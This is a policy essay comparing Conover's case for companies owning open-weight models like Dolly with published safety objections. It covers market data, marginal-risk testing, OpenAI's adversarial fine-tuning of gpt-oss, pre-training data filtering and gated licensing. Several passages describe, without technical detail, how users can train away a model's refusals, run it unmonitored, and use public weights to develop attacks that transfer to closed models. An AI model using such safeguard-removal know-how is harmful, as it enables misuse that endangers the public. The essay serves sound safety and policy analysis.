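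OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, has about 120 billion parameters and needs roughly 60 gigabytes of memory, so it fits on one large GPU. It scores 141 on Epoch AI's general index. The original GPT-4, released the same month as Dolly, scores 126. By this measure, a company with a single server can now own a better model than the best one OpenAI sold in March 2023, and Conover was right to expect something like this.

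The leading open models, however, can require much more hardware than Dolly. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz, and would need about 1,400 gigabytes of memory even when compressed. A machine with eight A100 GPUs, like the one that trained Dolly, has at most 640 gigabytes, so a company would need three such machines just to load the model.

Companies also struggle to keep such machines busy. In a September survey for VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 81% of enterprises running AI in production said the GPUs they used sat idle at least half the time. A machine that is idle half the time costs twice as much per answer as one that is always busy.

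### Who uses open models, and who earns from them?

Open models' share of business AI use fell and then recovered. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, reported that open models handled 13% of enterprise AI workloads in mid-2025, down from 19% six months before. For its November 2026 report, the firm surveyed 400 decision-makers at US companies. According to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, the open share had risen from 11% to 19% in a year. That is about the same share as in late 2024, but of a far larger market.

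Databricks' own figures show a much faster rise. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reported that open-weight models' share of its customers' token traffic rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November. The data cover more than 10,000 organizations that send requests through a Databricks gateway, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). A gateway makes it easy to switch between suppliers, so these customers may have adopted open models sooner than most. Because the share is measured in tokens, a few heavy users could also shift it.

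Price explains much of open models' appeal. According to Menlo, they cost an average of about $0.13 per million tokens, compared with $0.70 for closed models. If open models handle 19% of the tokens at those prices, they bring in only about 4% of the money. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took 69% of the $177 billion that enterprises spent on AI in 2026, up from 50% the year before. In January, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) had already described an "emerging oligopoly" in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, contrary to predictions that a flood of models would make the market more even. Open models have therefore spread some of AI's benefits, because customers keep what they save, but have not spread its profits very far.

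A company that uses an open model such as Kimi through a hosting service gets the low price but doesn't own the model, because someone else holds the weights. In VentureBeat's survey, 27% of the enterprises that answered couldn't say with confidence which of their models were open-weight. Few developers customize models. According to 观察者网's account of the Menlo report, 10% of AI developers did any further training of a model in 2026, up from 6%, and 91% of those relied on outside partners. Only about one developer in a hundred did it alone, more than three years after Dolly's makers offered a training recipe that took half an hour.

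The same report gives an example much closer to what Conover had in mind. Cursor, an American company that makes AI coding tools, made a model for its own product by further training an open one, using infrastructure from a company called Fireworks. The base model was Chinese. Chinese models now account for 89% of US enterprise spending on open models. Kimi alone accounts for 61%, while Llama, which Conover had thought might become the standard, accounts for 7%.

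## How does his case compare with safety objections to releasing weights?

Conover and his colleagues thought openness was good for safety. In *Free Dolly*, they argued that a broad community, rather than a few large companies, should deal with bias, accountability and AI safety. KMWorld reported this as Databricks' position. Ten people signed the post, so it isn't clear how much of the wording was Conover's.

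According to Bitlauncher's digest of the April 2023 interview, one reason for this view is that people who know about ethics or security can spot problems in a public model, while the alternative is to trust an internal team that may miss them. The digest doesn't attribute the argument to a speaker, but it may well be Conover's, since he was the guest.

In March, Conover and colleagues had warned that Dolly could produce false, biased or offensive text, and urged users to show good judgment. These are all faults that a well-meaning user would want to avoid. The post doesn't discuss people who want to use a model to do harm, although Conover had studied propaganda campaigns for his doctorate.

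He doesn't seem to have discussed catastrophic risk at any length elsewhere. The Hive Think Tank advertised a 2023 event with him as covering the "moral obligation to democratize and govern" the technology, but those are the organizers' words. When he discussed open models on Latent Space in 2024, he talked about benchmarks, costs and training data. He was "kind of hesitant" to speculate about a future in which AI does everything, because the possible paths diverge so much. He therefore has no worked-out answer to the main safety objections in his case for ownership.

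### Owners and attackers want the same things

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) gave the fullest early version of the safety objections in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They agreed that open release had done more good than harm so far, and didn't claim that any existing model was too risky to publish. They worried about future models that match or beat people at a broad range of mental work and could help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure.

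A provider that keeps the weights can refuse requests, watch for suspicious use and cut off a customer. If its model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, it can add safeguards for everyone or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these powers for good. People who download the model can leave out its filters and train it to stop refusing, and the developer doesn't see what they ask it. The developer can publish a safer version, but users may prefer the old one because a safety update, unlike most software updates, often takes away something the model could do.

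*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) was more favorable to openness but described much the same properties. Most of those properties also made ownership attractive to businesses.

| Property of public weights | What a business gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Almost anyone can get a copy | It needn't negotiate with the developer | Neither does the attacker |
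| Users can alter the model | It can train the model for its own tasks | Training can remove the model's refusals |
| The model runs on the user's machines | Sensitive data stays in-house | Harmful requests stay hidden |
| Nobody can recall the copies | No supplier can withdraw the model | A dangerous model stays available |
| The developer can't monitor use | No outsider reads its requests | No outsider notices the misuse |

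Dolly's half-hour of training illustrates the second row, because someone could undo a model's safeguards with equally cheap training. Running a model is also cheap. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost Meta at least $1.7 million to train, but that anyone could get an answer to a 750-word prompt for six cents or less. The high cost of pre-training therefore offers little protection once the weights are public.

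Anthropic's latest release depends on keeping the weights private. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the two products share an underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is generally available, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. If Anthropic published the weights, anyone could try to strip out Fable's safeguards, and vetting applicants for Mythos would achieve little. The drawback, which Conover would recognize, is that a biomedical laboratory has to ask Anthropic for the version it needs and Anthropic can refuse.

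### Outsiders can find problems, but can they fix them?

Dolly 2.0 was unusually easy to study because even the text used to train its base model was public. Kapoor and colleagues point out that weights alone aren't enough for some research. To learn where a model's biases come from, for example, researchers have to compare its behavior with its training data, which most developers of open models don't publish.

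Robust Intelligence, an outside company that sells AI risk management, published a risk assessment of Dolly 2.0. Researchers can also repeat an experiment years later if they have a copy of the model that nobody can change or retire. Some need a model without safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues mention a team that simulated human behavior, including toxic speech, which most closed models would have suppressed.

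Seger and colleagues tentatively concluded that openness favors attackers more in AI than in software. They explain that openness usually favors the defenders of ordinary software because attackers would probably have found a flaw anyway, a patch usually removes it completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch. Finding a problem in an AI model helps less because developers often don't understand the cause, their fixes tend to be partial, and old copies stay in use. Published weights can also expose other companies' models. Researchers used the weights of Vicuna and Llama 2 to develop attacks that also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

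They also argued that outsiders can test a closed model. A company can invite specialists to attack it before release, give researchers deeper access than customers get, or pay members of the public who report problems. OpenAI offered $20,000 in prizes for reports of problems with ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions, though few revealed problems its own testers hadn't already noticed.

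A company that controls access to its model may choose friendly testers, or steer research by deciding what to let people see. Seger and colleagues suggested that an independent body could decide who gets access. Without one, outsiders can study a closed model only on its owner's terms, which gives some force to the argument that weights should be released for scrutiny. That is a good reason to publish models like Dolly, whose faults can do limited damage, but a poor reason to publish a model that might help cause mass casualties, since an outsider who discovered that danger after release could only warn people.

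### How much danger does one release add?

Kapoor and colleagues' main reply was that critics should look at marginal risk, meaning the harm that releasing a model adds beyond what closed models and older tools, such as web search, already allow. Their test has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes. Applied to the fear that criminals would write scam emails with Dolly 2.0, it might go like this:

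1. Specify the threat. A scammer uses Dolly to write persuasive messages to chosen victims.
2. Assess the existing risk. Scammers already write their own messages, and they could download GPT-J or try to misuse ChatGPT.
3. Assess the existing defenses, such as spam filters and banks' checks on unusual payments.
4. Look for evidence that the release makes things worse. Dolly wrote much less well than ChatGPT, but OpenAI could monitor ChatGPT and nobody could monitor Dolly.
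5. Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against. Spam filters and payment checks work in the same way whoever wrote the message.
6. State what remains uncertain. A proper study would measure how many people fell for Dolly's messages.

Dolly probably passes the marginal risk test easily. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed research on seven kinds of misuse and found that most studies hadn't clearly assessed marginal risk. A few of the 25 authors worked for Meta or EleutherAI, which release open models, but the test is still reasonable because it requires critics to name a specific harm and say how the model would contribute to it.

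Its weakness is that a lack of evidence of danger doesn't show that a model is safe, and a developer can't reverse the release if evidence of danger appears later. The baseline also shifts with each release. If ten developers each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully claim to have added little danger, although the tenth model may be far more dangerous than anything available before the first. Comparing every release with a fixed baseline, such as what a person can do with web search alone, would avoid this problem.

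OpenAI made two such comparisons before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, to imitate a determined attacker. Seger and colleagues had recommended this kind of testing two years earlier. The altered model did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, which was itself below the level OpenAI classed as high risk. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open models.

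The comparison with o3 is more reassuring because it measures gpt-oss against a fixed level of danger, while the other comparison depends on what competitors had already published. Both also depend on how well OpenAI's staff imitated an attacker in 2025, but real attackers can keep using gpt-oss with methods discovered later.

### What has changed since Dolly

In 2023, Seger and colleagues quoted a forecast from Anthropic that language models probably had little effect on biological misuse at the time, but could have a serious effect in two to three years. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because, as it explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic took this step as a precaution and hadn't established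 that Opus 4 could provide such help.

Open models have almost certainly passed Opus 4 in general ability since then, because the best of them now trail Anthropic's much newer models by only months. General ability isn't the same as skill in biology, and a developer can try to improve the first without the second. But it would be hard to argue that open models in late 2026 are too weak to matter, as one easily could about Dolly.

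The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, recognizes that open-weight models bring research and commercial benefits, especially to people with fewer resources. It also gives the same warnings as Seger and colleagues about recall, safeguards and monitoring.

The most promising technical answer is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Stability AI did something similar with its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Users could easily disable the first version's safety filter, so for later versions the company removed inappropriate pictures from the training data.

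O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on language models in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered text about biological threats out of the pre-training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, the same size as one of the Dolly 2.0 models. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after pre-training, and lost little of their other ability.

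Most businesses would lose nothing they need by using filtered models. A company that drafts replies to support tickets has no use for knowledge about pathogens. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied with a question, so an attacker with the right documents could get around the filtering through retrieval. Filtering would also be much harder to apply to cybersecurity, because programmers need the same knowledge to fix flaws that attackers use to exploit them. And filtering has to happen during pre-training, so companies that fine-tune someone else's base model depend on that developer having done it.

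### Who gets to decide?

Safety rules can also concentrate power. Kapoor and colleagues object that the developer of a closed model alone decides what counts as acceptable behavior for everyone who uses it. If many products depend on the same few models, they may all fail in the same way. This is the best argument on the Dolly side because it applies even when a closed model is safer and its developer means well.

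Seger and colleagues took the worry seriously and warned that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage over competitors. But they doubted that publishing weights would help much, because few organizations can afford to train a leading model. A developer can even gain influence by publishing one, since it can adopt outsiders' improvements and hire people who already know its tools. They preferred citizens' assemblies, elected oversight boards and regulation. These democratic controls could address the problem more directly, but most are still proposals, whereas a company can download an open model today.

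Governments have mostly favored openness. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) encourages open-weight models, partly because many businesses and governments have sensitive data that they can't send to a closed provider. Conover and colleagues had made a very similar argument two years earlier. The plan leaves the decision to release with the developer. The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some duties, unless they are among the most powerful models, which it classes as posing systemic risk.

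In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare. Early access matters more for an open-weight model, because it is the government's last good chance to act. The release of weights is permanent, which protects a business from losing its model but also stops a government from removing a dangerous one. Export controls like those the government used on Anthropic that month would come too late.

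### Where ownership and safety conflict

Conover's case hardly conflicts with the safety objections when the model is one like Dolly. The conflict begins when a model could give an ordinary criminal or a small group serious help in causing mass harm once users have removed its safeguards. There is no agreed test for when a model reaches that point. A model can reach it while still well behind the best closed models, so Seger and colleagues avoided defining the danger by distance from the frontier. Open models lag closed ones by three to ten months, which gives defenders some time to prepare but doesn't make the open models safe.

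Many businesses can stay below that point. A firm that wants to sort documents or draft replies can own a small model and may never need one that can plan a cyberattack. The hard cases are firms that want the most capable models for difficult work but can't let their data leave their premises. For some of them, a provider's model in a private cloud may be an acceptable compromise.

Developers could also license weights to selected companies, an option Seger and colleagues discussed as "gated download". The developer would check each applicant's identity, plans, past activities and funding, and mark each copy so that it could trace a leak. The customer would own the model in Conover's sense. The developer would know which customers had a copy, but it couldn't easily monitor them or check that they had deleted it when told to.

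The main danger is that someone leaks the weights, which has the same effect as publishing them. Meta gave LLaMA only to approved researchers, but the weights were on the public internet a week later. If each licensed company independently has a 1% chance of leaking its copy in a given year, the chance that at least one of *n* companies does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for ten companies and 63% for a hundred. The 1% is invented, but at any plausible rate the risk rises quickly as companies are added.

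Restricted licensing could therefore suit a dozen hospitals, banks or defense contractors with good security, but it couldn't safely give a dangerous model to "every company", the range of users Conover and colleagues hoped to reach in 2023.
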